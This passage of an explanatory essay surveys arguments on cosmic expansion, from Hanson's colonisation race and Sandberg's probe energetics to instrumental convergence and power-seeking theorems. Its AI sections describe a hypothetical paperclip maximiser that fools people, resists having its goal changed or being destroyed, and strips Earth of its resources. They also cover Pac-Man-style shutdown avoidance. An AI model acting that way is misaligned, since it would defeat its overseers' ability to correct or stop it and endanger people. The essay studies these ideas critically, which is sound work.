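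Whether the guards could go unnoticed depends partly on who is right about the physics. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star loses less than 0.1% of its mass by shining, so a civilisation that can turn mass into energy could let the stars burn while it slept. But if Bennett and his co-authors are right, starlight that escapes into the cold sky is a permanent loss of something the civilisation could have used without reducing what it could do later. It would then have a reason to capture the light, and astronomers might notice the missing stars.

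## Hanson's colonisation race: selection among advanced minds

Hanson had already made a selection calculation for civilisations that spread when he complained that Ćirković had none to support compact ones. It appears in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998), which aimed to replace astronomers' intuitions about alien societies with economic theory. Hanson assumed that colonists could start out with almost any goals and would plan their voyages as well as possible. He then asked which of them would make up the frontier after a very long time.

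### Seeds and oases

In the model, space is a desert dotted with oases, such as stars. A seed is anything that can land at an oasis and build industry there. The colony it founds grows for some years and then launches its own seeds, which fly past many nearer oases before they land. Nobody can reserve an oasis, so each goes to whoever gets there first.

Three quantities determine how many successors a colony has:

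- R is the resources the colony has built up when it launches, after paying for the launching equipment.
- C is the cost of each seed, which is higher for seeds that fly faster or survive collisions better.
- A is the number of seeds that must leave for one, on average, to survive the flight.

The colony can launch R/C seeds, so the average number that survive is

G = R/(C·A).

If a colony grows for s years and its seeds then fly x light-years at speed v, one generation takes T = s + x/v years. The lineage's average speed is x/T, which is lower than v because of the stops. Hanson's condition is that colonists at the frontier achieve the greatest x/T for which G is at least 1.

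If G were below 1, the lineage would die out. If it were above 1, some colonists could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, land fewer seeds and still survive as a line. They would pull ahead of the others and become the new frontier. This continues until G is exactly 1, so however many seeds a frontier colony launches, on average only one founds a new colony. (On a curved front, which has more space ahead of it, slightly more must survive.)

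The plants in Hamilton and May's meadow also leave one successor each, but only because every site is full. At Hanson's frontier almost every site ahead is empty, so colonists could multiply, but any that multiply fall behind.

As a made-up example, suppose seeds fly at a fifth of the speed of light, and collisions destroy half of the remaining seeds every 10 light-years. The table shows how many seeds a colony can launch after growing for different lengths of time, and how far those seeds can fly before only one is left.

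| Years of growth | Seeds launched | Flight (light-years) | Years per generation | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 50 | 350 | 0.143 |
| 200 | 16,384 | 140 | 900 | 0.156 |
| 400 | 1.05 million | 200 | 1,400 | 0.143 |
| 800 | 16.8 million | 240 | 2,000 | 0.120 |

The fastest lineage launches after 200 years. A colony that launches after 100 years misses its fastest growth, and one that waits longer than 200 spends too much time growing slowly. Hanson shows more generally that when seeds face a constant risk per light-year, frontier colonists don't leave an oasis until growth there has begun to slow.

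In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter about our descendants a million years from now, Hanson concludes that frontier colonists would spend very little on luxuries and would ignore what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. A colony that launches after 200 years can have two successors instead of one if it aims at oases 130 light-years away, because twice as many seeds survive the shorter flight. Its lineage then averages 0.153 of light speed, and after a million years it is about 2,600 light-years behind one that settled for a single successor. A colony that spends half its resources on art or comfort falls behind by the same distance, because with half as many seeds it also has to aim 10 light-years nearer.

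Colonists would devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher. If a seed could fly twice as far before facing the same risk of destruction, only 128 seeds instead of 16,384 would need to leave for one to survive a flight of 140 light-years, so colonists could use 128 times as many resources on each. In Hanson's example, a million seeds that are twice as tough are as good as a trillion ordinary ones.

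Even a small difference in average speed eventually determines who is at the front. If one strategy averages 0.10 of light speed and another 0.11, the faster leads by 10,000 light-years after a million years. Only the faster colonists will have got that far, whether they began as half the population or one in a million, as long as their line survived.

The fastest cane toads end up at the front of an invasion in much the same way, but toads can't plan. Hanson's colonists can calculate how far to travel and when to launch, so selection acts mainly on what they want. After enough generations, selection leaves the front to the colonists who care most about staying there, and they deliberately choose how to do it.

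### What the race leaves behind

Many colonists fall behind the front through bad luck. Others have already taken the best oases by the time they arrive, so these colonists stay longer at each stop, launch more seeds on slower and shorter flights, and settle for poorer sites. They also take bigger risks, because only a gamble that is unlikely to succeed can return them to the front. But they still won't accept very slow growth, so they would abandon an oasis before using anything that takes a long time to exploit, which might include most of a star's light and mass.

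In 1998 Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning tree trunks almost untouched. Long after the front had passed, a region would contain few colonists, a lot of unused material and some oases where nobody had landed. An intense race for resources could therefore leave many of them unused, contrary to the saying about niches.

The 2008 chapter describes these regions very differently. A lineage can stay competitive even if colonies far behind the front occasionally divert a tiny fraction of their resources to people who give up the race and stay. Because defending a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering one, these settlers could keep what they held and spread to deserted oases nearby. Hanson thinks this is likely, and that it would fill a dead and empty region.

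The race selects against leaving settlers behind, but only weakly. In the invented example, even diverting 1% of a colony's resources before launch would put its lineage only about 36 light-years behind after a million years, roughly a quarter of one flight. Luck could easily hide such a small difference. Hanson therefore calls the choice of who stays behind "somewhat arbitrary", although those settlers would determine how most of the colonised volume is used. His calculation is much more informative about the frontier than about the region behind it.

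Competition could favour cooperation. Hanson imagines groups of related colonists who avoid aiming at the same oases and join forces against outsiders. Groups that did this well would take up more and more of the front.

### What the calculation assumes

Hanson states his assumptions openly, and several of them could easily be false. The table shows what would follow in each case.

| Assumption | If it is false |
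|---|---|
| Colonists' values vary, and colonies mostly inherit them | If all colonists share the same values, the front moves at whatever speed they prefer. If colonies don't inherit values, a fast colony's successors are no faster than average. |
| Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases | Colonists with secure claims can take their time, because arriving first gains them nothing. |
| The front passes through many generations | The mix of colonists stays close to what it was at the start. |
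| Technology has stopped improving, and everyone has it | Later ships can overtake earlier ones, and a government at home can send faster ships after anyone who disobeys. |
| Neighbouring oases gain little by working together | Settled regions can outproduce the frontier and overrun it. |
| Defence is much cheaper than conquest | Strong latecomers can take oases from whoever arrived first. |

The assumption about property rights is plausible for a frontier that moves at a large fraction of light speed, since an enforcer would struggle to catch anyone there. The assumption about working together departs most from human experience. Hanson acknowledges that in recent times people far behind the frontier have competed successfully with people on it, because large economies are more productive, but he assumes that oases light-years apart would gain little from working together.

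Hanson also acknowledges that the 1998 paper largely leaves out slower waves of colonists with different values, who could follow the first wave and use what it left. He thinks this may be the paper's most serious omission. A second wave from the same origin, moving at 79% of the first wave's speed, would at any time have reached about half the volume the first had (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). If such waves are common, even resources that are slow to exploit may not remain unused for long.

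### Rivals who can wait

A civilisation that wants something other than speed might be able to keep up with one that wants only speed. Assadi traces this reply to a 2012 argument by the researcher Carl Shulman. For example, a civilisation that wants to fill galaxies with people living good lives can expand as fast as any other until no empty space is left within reach, and only then start using the resources it holds.

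Waiting in this way could slow a lineage's spread very little. A seed already has to carry instructions for building an industry, so instructions about what to do with it afterwards would add hardly any mass. If they slowed the lineage by one part in a billion, it would be one light-year behind after a billion light-years, which is less than the distance from the Sun to the nearest star. The expansion of the universe also puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, which limits how far any lineage can travel, so such a small lag would never grow large enough to matter.

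The plan requires self-control over a very long time. A lineage that forgot its original purpose and cared only about racing would compete just as well, and would keep racing after the others had stopped. Assadi suggests that artificial minds could use digital error correction to keep their goals from changing, which would leave less variation for selection to act on.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* applies a similar idea to AI systems. An AI with good aims can gather resources in exactly the same way as an AI with bad aims, except that the resources go to a different owner.

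A civilisation can't copy a rival's strategy if doing so would destroy what it is racing for. A rival that valued speed for its own sake would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A civilisation that wanted galaxies to live in would not do the same, and it would have little to offer the rival in return for slowing down. Two civilisations that both wanted to use the galaxies they reached could gain from agreeing to burn less. The advantage of recklessness therefore depends on how much extra speed burning a galaxy gives.

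### The price of speed

The energy needed to launch a probe rises steeply near the speed of light. A probe of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), and γ grows without limit as v approaches the speed of light, c. A faster probe also needs more fuel to brake. The table uses the braking formula from *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) for a perfect rocket, which turns its fuel entirely into light. The table ignores the expansion of the universe and gives the launch energy as the mass that would have to be turned completely into energy.

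| Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass per kg delivered | Launch energy per kg delivered (kg of matter) | Years to fly a million light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 kg | 0.27 | 2,000,000 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 kg | 2.0 | 1,250,000 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 kg | 5.6 | 1,111,000 |
| 0.99 | 14 kg | 86 | 1,010,000 |
| 0.999 | 45 kg | 955 | 1,001,000 |

Travelling at 0.999 of light speed instead of 0.99 takes about 3.5 times as much kinetic energy and shortens the journey by less than 1%. Over a million light-years, that saves about 9,000 years, which could be worth the energy in a race where the first to arrive takes everything.

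Physical hazards may limit a probe's speed before energy does. At 94% of light speed, the thin gas between the stars would hit each square metre of the probe's front with about 150 kilowatts, roughly a hundred times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A single large grain of dust could destroy the probe. Once every competitor has reached the highest speed a probe can survive, none of them gains by spending more energy on speed.

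Sandberg calculates how fast a group could go if it used all its matter for the race. It turns a fraction f into probes and the rest into launch energy. With perfect conversion,

γ = 1/f, and so v = c√(1 − f²).

A group that burned half its matter would reach 87% of light speed, and one that burned nine-tenths would reach 99.5%. This seems to support Hanson's picture of colonists who use up everything they have, though what they have at the start is only a tiny part of what they are racing to claim.

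The group can also gather more energy before it leaves. The volume it collects matter from grows with the cube of the radius, so a modest increase in radius supplies far more energy. Even for γ = 100 million, far beyond what known materials could survive, the group would need to collect from a region only 464 times as wide as for γ = 2. Sandberg says that one solar system could supply the launches at γ = 2, so the extreme case would need at most the equivalent of 100 million solar systems. That is about 1% of a galaxy with 10 billion stars, and billions of galaxies are within reach. He concludes that the energy for a very fast expansion is a very small share of what it can claim.

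A group can win the race by gathering matter before it launches. In one of Sandberg's examples, the destination is 200 light-years away. A group with most of the initial resources leaves at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival can reach only 55% and would take 361 years if it flew directly. If the rival first collects matter from nearby systems, it can launch at a higher speed and arrive after 214 years. It beats the richer group if it gathers for between about 7 and 40 years. The richer group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby systems itself.

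Sandberg allows two exceptions to his conclusion that colonisers would burn few resources. The journey may be so dangerous that a group has to launch enormous numbers of probes for one to arrive. Competitors who have all reached the speed limit may also launch extra probes to improve their chances of arriving first.

This second exception could be expensive. Suppose n groups compete for a galaxy, and each can expect a share equal to its share of total spending on probes. If the galaxy is worth 1, a group that spends c while the others spend S in total gains c/(c + S) − c. It does best when S/(c + S)² = 1. If all groups are alike, S = (n − 1)c, so each spends (n − 1)/n², and together they spend

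(n − 1)/n.

Two competing groups waste half the value of the galaxy, and ten waste 90%. A single coordinated group has no reason to send extra probes. Sandberg's argument shows that speed alone needn't use up much of the universe, but it doesn't rule out waste from launching too many probes. The amount wasted therefore depends more on the number of independent competitors than on how fast they can travel.

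Sandberg and Hanson also disagree about how many generations the colonisation race would have. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly fly a million light-years without stopping. If Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launches to other galaxies are feasible, the race would have too few generations for selection to change what colonists want. Nobody has flown a probe even one light-year, so the question remains open.

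### Rules before the first departures

Despite his doubts about large-scale waste, Sandberg warns that settlement could go badly if it begins without good ground rules, because nobody can enforce coordination over vast distances. The scenario in Hanson's 2008 chapter depends on the same limit, because it arises only if colonists get away before anyone has coordinated their behaviour. Hanson calls the period when coordination would have to be secured the "crucial era". It begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible and ends once enough varied colonists are beyond the reach of threats and rewards from home.

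While the home economy is growing quickly, the government can send better-equipped ships after anyone who leaves without permission. Suppose deserters leave at 0.10 of light speed, and a century later the government launches ships that fly at 0.11. The government's ships catch up 1,100 years after the deserters left, 110 light-years from home. Ships no faster than the deserters' would never catch up, and ships flying at 0.101 would do so only 10,100 years after the deserters left, by which time the deserters may have founded several generations of colonies.

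Hanson's result about launch dates makes the race harder to regulate. Colonists who want to win have little reason to leave while growth at home is still speeding up. The most competitive of them would leave just as slowing growth made it difficult to retaliate against them. A government that waited for the first departures before agreeing on rules might be too late.

Controlling the speed of expansion throughout would take extensive coordination. Hanson describes an extreme case in which a strong central government lasts a million years, and every colonist works to prevent unusual values in neighbours, descendants and their own future selves. Colonisation would then be slow if they all wanted it to be. He doesn't predict that competition will escape control, but he estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. Those odds are modest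 but high enough to take seriously, given how much might be at stake.

Before anyone leaves, one actor might become powerful enough to decide who is allowed to launch. In the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a reader suggests that whoever first starts building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would probably gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, unless advanced AI had already given someone that advantage.

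Independent powers would have to reach an agreement and trust each other to keep it. Assadi considers machines that rivals build together to enforce a treaty. Such machines could perhaps travel with every colony ship, but each side would need to be sure that the other had not hidden a fault in the design. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for checking nuclear disarmament that looked sound but was secretly rigged. The winning program could accept an object with hardly any fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

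Recent history may make competition look weaker than it will eventually be. Assadi points out that technology now changes so fast that selection has little time to spread the institutions best suited to any one stage. Income per person is also far above subsistence, which leaves people room to pursue things that give no competitive advantage. If technology stops improving, as Hanson assumes, the same practices could remain advantageous for a very long time and displace the alternatives. Competition could also change people's values, so that by the time they could choose their future, they would no longer choose what their ancestors wanted.

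To prevent this, coordination might have to last a very long time, though not for ever. Assadi notes that a world government that held together for a million years and then broke up would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time that Earth can still support life. If there were still empty galaxies within reach, its successor states could start the race it had prevented. If defence was easier than attack, the government's surest way to prevent a later race would be to claim everything within reach itself, because its successors would then have much less to gain by racing.

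## The paperclip maximiser: expansion as a means to any goal

A mind with no inherited urge to spread might still want steel, sunlight or room to work. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly every capable AI system would. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the argument, agents with almost any goal will converge on the same "basic drives", such as acquiring resources, because these increase their influence and freedom of action. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI.)

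Bostrom named this idea instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*. He claims that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes resources, survival, unchanged goals, better thinking and better technology. Much of the later dispute is about whether the inference holds.

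A goal can lead an agent to expand even if it has nothing to do with matter or territory. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and turns the Earth into computers to search for a proof. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* defines the claim more exactly. It considers the best strategy for every goal that has a short description, and calls a feature, such as gathering energy, convergent if most of those strategies share it. Its examples include an agent that wants paperclips, one that wants diamonds and one that only wants to keep a button pressed.

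### From one factory to the asteroids

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is the best-known example. Its only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist in the end.

The system might begin with one factory and a stock of steel wire. It could bend all the wire into clips at once, but a second factory would produce far more clips in the long run, so it builds that instead. It improves its designs and buys more steel. It tries to stop anyone from destroying it or changing its goal, because it expects that either would lead to fewer clips. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes how a clever enough system might fool people, amass resources and eventually turn as much matter as it can into clips.

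A paperclip maximiser has no reason to stop expanding at the edge of the Earth's atmosphere. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probe weighs 35 tonnes, and its launch energy is equivalent to about 5 tonnes of matter, so each launch uses up the equivalent of roughly 40 million one-gram clips. A metallic asteroid one kilometre across weighs about 4 billion tonnes. The probe would be worth launching even with a one in 100 million chance of reaching such an asteroid and turning it into clips.

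The maximiser doesn't value descendants, although its expansion would look from a distance like life filling a niche. It values a copy of itself only for the clips the copy will add, and any copy might develop a different goal, so it has a reason to build few. Once there was nothing left to gather or guard against, it would turn its factories, probes and most of its own hardware into clips, which for a species would mean extinction.

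Because only the final number of paperclips matters to the maximiser, it could gather material for a billion years before making any. It would still have a reason to claim distant galaxies early, before they move out of reach.

Like the mining company, the maximiser would stop where collecting more matter used up more than it gained. For example, it would leave the thin gas between the stars alone if collecting a tonne of it took more than a tonne of matter as fuel. It would occupy and use nearly everything worth having, but make only as many copies of itself as the work required.

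### A drive to dominate

Heylighen traced the drive to acquire things to natural selection. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have similarly argued that a wish to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites both among those who suspect that fears of power-seeking AI come from imagining machines as people.

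The paperclip maximiser has no drive to dominate. Pinker and LeCun seem right that intelligence alone doesn't produce one, but the maximiser would expand without it. It wants steel only to make clips, much as Bostrom's taxpayers file their returns without any urge to file. It would leave another planet alone if taking it would reduce the final number of clips, while an agent with a drive for territory might take it anyway.

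Omohundro's word "drives" makes this difference easy to miss. Whether power would be useful to a being that felt no urge to seek it depends on how much resources would help it achieve its goals. Two groups of researchers have tried to work this out mathematically.

### Taking from a region the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe divided into regions. The agent scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. Its actions can consume resources, and some produce more. It knows what every action will do and chooses the best plan its resources allow.

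The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in a region that returns all the resources it uses and produces extra ones. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them.

Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, meaning it gives all of the region's states the same score. Suppose also that a cheap lunch there would provide enough resources for a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the region, because a plan that includes the cheap lunch does better elsewhere than any plan that takes nothing, and no worse in the region itself.

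A small version of their example, the Bit Universe, illustrates this with numbers. It has two regions, home and far, each with four cells that hold a 0 or a 1. The agent can burn any cell to gain one unit of energy, which permanently ruins the cell, and it can spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It starts with no energy. Home has four 0s, and the agent wants as many 1s there as possible. The far region has four 1s, each worth w to the agent.

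| Plan | Home at the end | Far region at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the far region alone | Two 1s, two burnt cells | Four 1s | 2 + 4w |
| Burn the far region | Four 1s | Four burnt cells | 4 |

Burning only some of the far cells never scores higher than both of these plans. An agent indifferent to the far region (w = 0) burns it and doubles its score from 2 to 4. An agent that cares a little also burns it, because sparing it scores higher only if 2 + 4w > 4, or w > 1/2. More generally, the agent takes a region's resources if using them elsewhere raises its score by more than the region's state could ever affect it.

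Even an agent that cares may not leave the region as it found it. Suppose two of the far cells hold 0s and w is 0.9. The 0s are worth nothing to the agent, so its best plan is to spare the two 1s and burn the two 0s, even if someone living there values the 0s.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the theorems will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems are useful because they show what the argument assumes. The agent must gain more resources than it uses in taking them, which it might not do if the journey used up too many or the residents fought back. It must also have some use for what it takes. If home had held three 1s and a single 0, the agent would have needed to burn only one far cell, so an agent whose goal has an upper limit may need to take much less.

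### What the Earth is worth to an indifferent machine

Frank Tipler, who expected probes to fill the galaxy, argued in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful AI systems would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundance elsewhere wouldn't protect the Earth, because an agent that can mine the asteroids can mine the Earth as well. It will spare the Earth only if it would lose more than it gained by taking the Earth's resources. They estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in living matter.

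In the model, the agent trades only while trade brings in more than it could get by force. This is the paper's answer to writers who expect machines to trade with us because cooperation is useful for nearly any goal.

Nate Soares repeats the argument about the Earth in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adding that the biosphere would freeze anyway if a machine enclosed the Sun to collect its light. In a reply there, Paul Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI system between a billionth and a trillionth of its total resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay it by perhaps a month. Because the gain is so small, even a very weak preference about humans, for or against, would determine what the system did. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would pay much more than that for many goals, such as protecting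 nature.

Christiano's point fits the Bit Universe, where an agent spares a region if it values the region more than what it would gain by stripping it. If the gain is a billionth of all resources, a billionth of the agent's concern might be enough. Soares answers that making a machine care even slightly about the right thing is almost as hard as getting its goals right. Christiano also thinks a fight between powerful AI systems is more likely than indifference to cause human extinction, because a lead of a few days could decide the winner even if it added almost nothing to total resources. Soares doesn't expect such fights to last long.

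The argument for gathering resources supports a fairly strong prediction about most of the matter within an agent's reach, but a much weaker one about any particular small place.

### Keeping options open

Turner and colleagues ask instead how many possible goals would make a given move the best one. They use Markov decision processes, a standard way to model an agent that moves step by step between states of the world. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward.

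In a simple case, a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches state A, where someone switches it off for good. If it goes right, it enters a room from which it can move to B or C and stay there. Only the long-run reward matters. Suppose the three final states have rewards of 5, 1 and 0, but we don't know which state has which reward.

| Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C | Best move |
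|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | Left |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | Left |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | Right |

Going right is best in four cases out of six, whatever numbers are chosen. Whenever going left is best, swapping the rewards at A and B makes going right best, so each case that favours left has a matching case that favours right. Going right is also best in the remaining cases, where C has the highest reward. If the room led to 99 final states instead of two, going right would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

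They define an agent's power in a state s as its average ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The average is over possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power at A is 1/2, the average of one draw, and the power in the room is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

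A switched-off agent can't reach any other state, so in many environments avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where a player who cares about long-run reward should usually avoid the ghosts, even if the rewards have nothing to do with the game's normal score.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but their results don't prove it. The conjecture is natural, since fuel and materials let an agent reach more places and build more things. But an agent can also keep its options open by leaving resources unspent. The results support occupying space, or at least keeping access to it, more strongly than they support using the resources there, and they give agents no reason to multiply.

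The proofs also apply only to perfectly optimal agents that can fully observe a world with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they give an example where seeking power would be suboptimal for most reward functions.

### Worth having and worth pursuing

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues that agents will probably pursue resources because resources would be useful to them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, denies that this follows. He could do a great deal with a billion dollars, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he would rather have the time it would take. Similarly, if a machine's only goal were to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would just delay the milk.

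Some defenders answer that getting resources would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so what counts as one depends on the agent's desires. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should therefore hesitate to assume that a machine won't mind the effort much.

He then tests the idea by choosing desires at random. Each complete way the world could go gets its own score, independent of the others. In any single decision, an agent with these desires is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, so it is as likely to leave an asteroid alone as to mine it.

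In decisions with several steps, he does find a bias towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize on each of five days, and taking one ends the game. It will pass up the first prize four times out of five, because the first has only a one in five chance of being its favourite.

But this isn't the same as a bias towards survival or wealth. Gallow imagines a game in which the agent can stop and be sure to live, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. With up to ten rounds, there are eleven plans and ten begin with roulette, so an agent equally likely to adopt any plan would probably pull the trigger. He also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires, but none towards gathering resources in general.

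It isn't surprising that single decisions show no bias towards resources, since they include no later step at which the agent could use them. Random desires are also very unlike any goal a person would recognise. Suppose an agent can end up with a mine and a hundred clips, or with no mine and fifty clips. If it scores the two outcomes at random, it is equally likely to choose either, but if it prefers more clips, it will choose the outcome with the mine.

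Arbital's version considers only goals with short descriptions, which are closer to the goals a designed machine might have. But Gallow is right that to say most goals favour gathering resources, we need some idea of which goals advanced minds are likely to have. He argues that only empirical work can tell us that.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that the claim may have limited predictive value because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. For instance, a colony beside a bright star would have more energy, while one in a rich asteroid belt would have more metal, and which gives an agent more power depends on the agent's goals.

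### Gathering some and taking everything

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) accepts that power can be useful but questions how far agents would go to get it. He distinguishes the claim that agents will pursue something useful from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

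He finds the theorem about indifferent agents plausible but not very informative. He cares little for the welfare of coffee beans, and he grinds them up every morning. In the Bit Universe, the agent's concern for each region is just a number that the designers presumably choose, and they could choose a high number for the region where humans live. In the two-region example, they would set w above one half.

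Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent's valuing a region highly would not be enough to protect the people in it, because human preferences are complicated and the agent could still rearrange the region in ways they would hate. Thorstad replies that this may be true, but their theorems don't show it. His objection weakens the case against machines that we build with ourselves in mind. It applies less to machines built elsewhere, since an alien designer would have no particular reason to make them value the Earth highly.

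He objects that Turner and colleagues' results depend on how many states the modeller includes. He imagines replacing the state in which the agent is switched off with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If state A at the fork becomes three such states, then three of the five final states are on the left, and going right is best for only two-fifths of possible rewards instead of two-thirds.

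Thorstad thinks both replies are awkward for Turner and colleagues. If a sensible agent would treat all the states in Dreamland as much the same, then counting states was a poor way to predict its behaviour. If it would treat them as different, designers could keep it harmless by offering it a large enough Dreamland. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although designers will choose some more often than others. They say designers may still find it hard to choose rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

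Thorstad's objection seems strong against using the count to predict what a particular machine will do, but the paperclip maximiser example doesn't depend on the count. If we know that an agent wants as many paperclips as possible, we can infer directly that more steel would help it. We don't know how many advanced minds would have goals of that kind.

### An agent that drops its goal

Filling galaxies would take millions of years, so an expansion that serves a goal could end early if the agent dropped that goal. Bostrom and Omohundro expect agents to guard against this. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it. Once it has abandoned the goal, instrumental rationality no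 longer requires it to take those means. Their argument doesn't weaken the case for gathering resources while the agent still has the goal.

Gallow rejects most of Bostrom's list but accepts that, in many cases, agents will tend to preserve their desires. In one example, an agent can keep its present desires and then choose between two outcomes, or adopt new desires that would make it choose the first. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two possibilities, rather than just one. If the scores it gives all the possibilities come from the same random distribution, it will prefer to keep its desires two times out of three. Gallow's claim is about what agents are likely to prefer, so it could be true even if it is never irrational for an agent to change its desires.

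A reader of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objected on LessWrong that the dispute seems to be about words, and that the agents to worry about are those that want something as firmly as Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. That seems right for the paperclip maximiser. It would refuse to stop caring about clips because it would expect fewer clips to result.

Other minds may be less fixed on a single goal. People give up lifelong ambitions without any error in reasoning, and an advanced mind might likewise begin to settle the galaxy and then lose interest. The expansion might continue anyway, because self-replicating probes it had already launched would still be following their old instructions.

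## Agents whose goals can be satisfied

Many goals are satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources fulfils them and more adds little or nothing. Someone who wants a clean kitchen, for example, stops when the kitchen is clean, and more mops would be no use to them. A paperclip maximiser's goal is not satiable, because more steel always lets it make more paperclips. If most advanced minds had satiable goals, they might take one planetary system, or even one warehouse, and leave the rest of space alone.

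An agent could have enough in at least four ways:

- Its goal has a fixed target, such as making a million paperclips.
- It always prefers more clips, but each extra clip adds less, and its utility (the score it gives an outcome) can never exceed some limit.
- Its goal covers only a certain time or place, such as the number of clips in one warehouse at the end of the year.
- It doesn't maximise anything. It looks for a plan that is good enough and stops looking when it finds one.

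### When more is worth almost nothing

Take an agent whose utility has a limit of 1:

U = 1 − exp(−r/k).

An agent might have the utility function 1 − e^(−r/k), where r is the amount of resources it has and k sets how quickly its utility approaches the limit of 1. With r = k, its utility is 63% of the limit, and doubling its resources would raise that to 86%, a gain of 23 percentage points. With r = 20k, its utility is within about two billionths of the limit, so doubling its resources can add no more than that.

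Suppose the agent can send out an expedition, after which it will either have double its resources or, with probability q, lose everything. It should send the expedition if (1 − q) × U(2r) is greater than U(r).

| Resources | Gain in utility from doubling | Highest acceptable chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| k | 0.23 | 27% |
| 5k | 0.0067 | 0.67% |
| 20k | 0.000000002 | 1 in 485 million |

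A one-in-a-million chance of provoking a stronger rival would stop the agent with 20k from expanding, but would barely affect the decision of the agent with k. If the chance were one in a billion, both would expand. The richer agent still prefers more resources to fewer, so a tiny gain is enough when expansion has almost no downside.

Having to spend resources on expansion wouldn't stop the agent either. The agent with 20k places little value on additional resources, but it also loses little by spending some on a probe. If the probe is certain to return more than it used, launching it leaves the agent better off. So this agent will choose not to expand only if expansion endangers what it already has or harms something else it cares about.

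### One preference that is never satisfied

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would probably not be content with a limited share of resources. In "Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves", an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that some preferences are satiable. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but nobody on land stockpiles oxygen canisters without end. But people also want to make the world better, which has no obvious stopping point, so someone with both preferences can always use more resources.

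They expect an AI system to have many complicated preferences. If even one is never fully satisfied, the system will prefer to use everything left in the universe on it. The system would also prefer to use everything left if it always doubted whether it had achieved a goal, or if it had something to defend until the end of time.

The formula above shows how a small preference can dominate an agent's choices. If the agent with 20k had a second preference that added a millionth of a unit of utility for every k of resources, without limit, doubling its resources would add 0.00002 units from the second preference, about ten thousand times as much as from the first. If a galaxy contained 100 billion times k, gaining it would add 100,000 units from the second preference, and the agent would gamble everything it had on a one in 50,000 chance of getting it.

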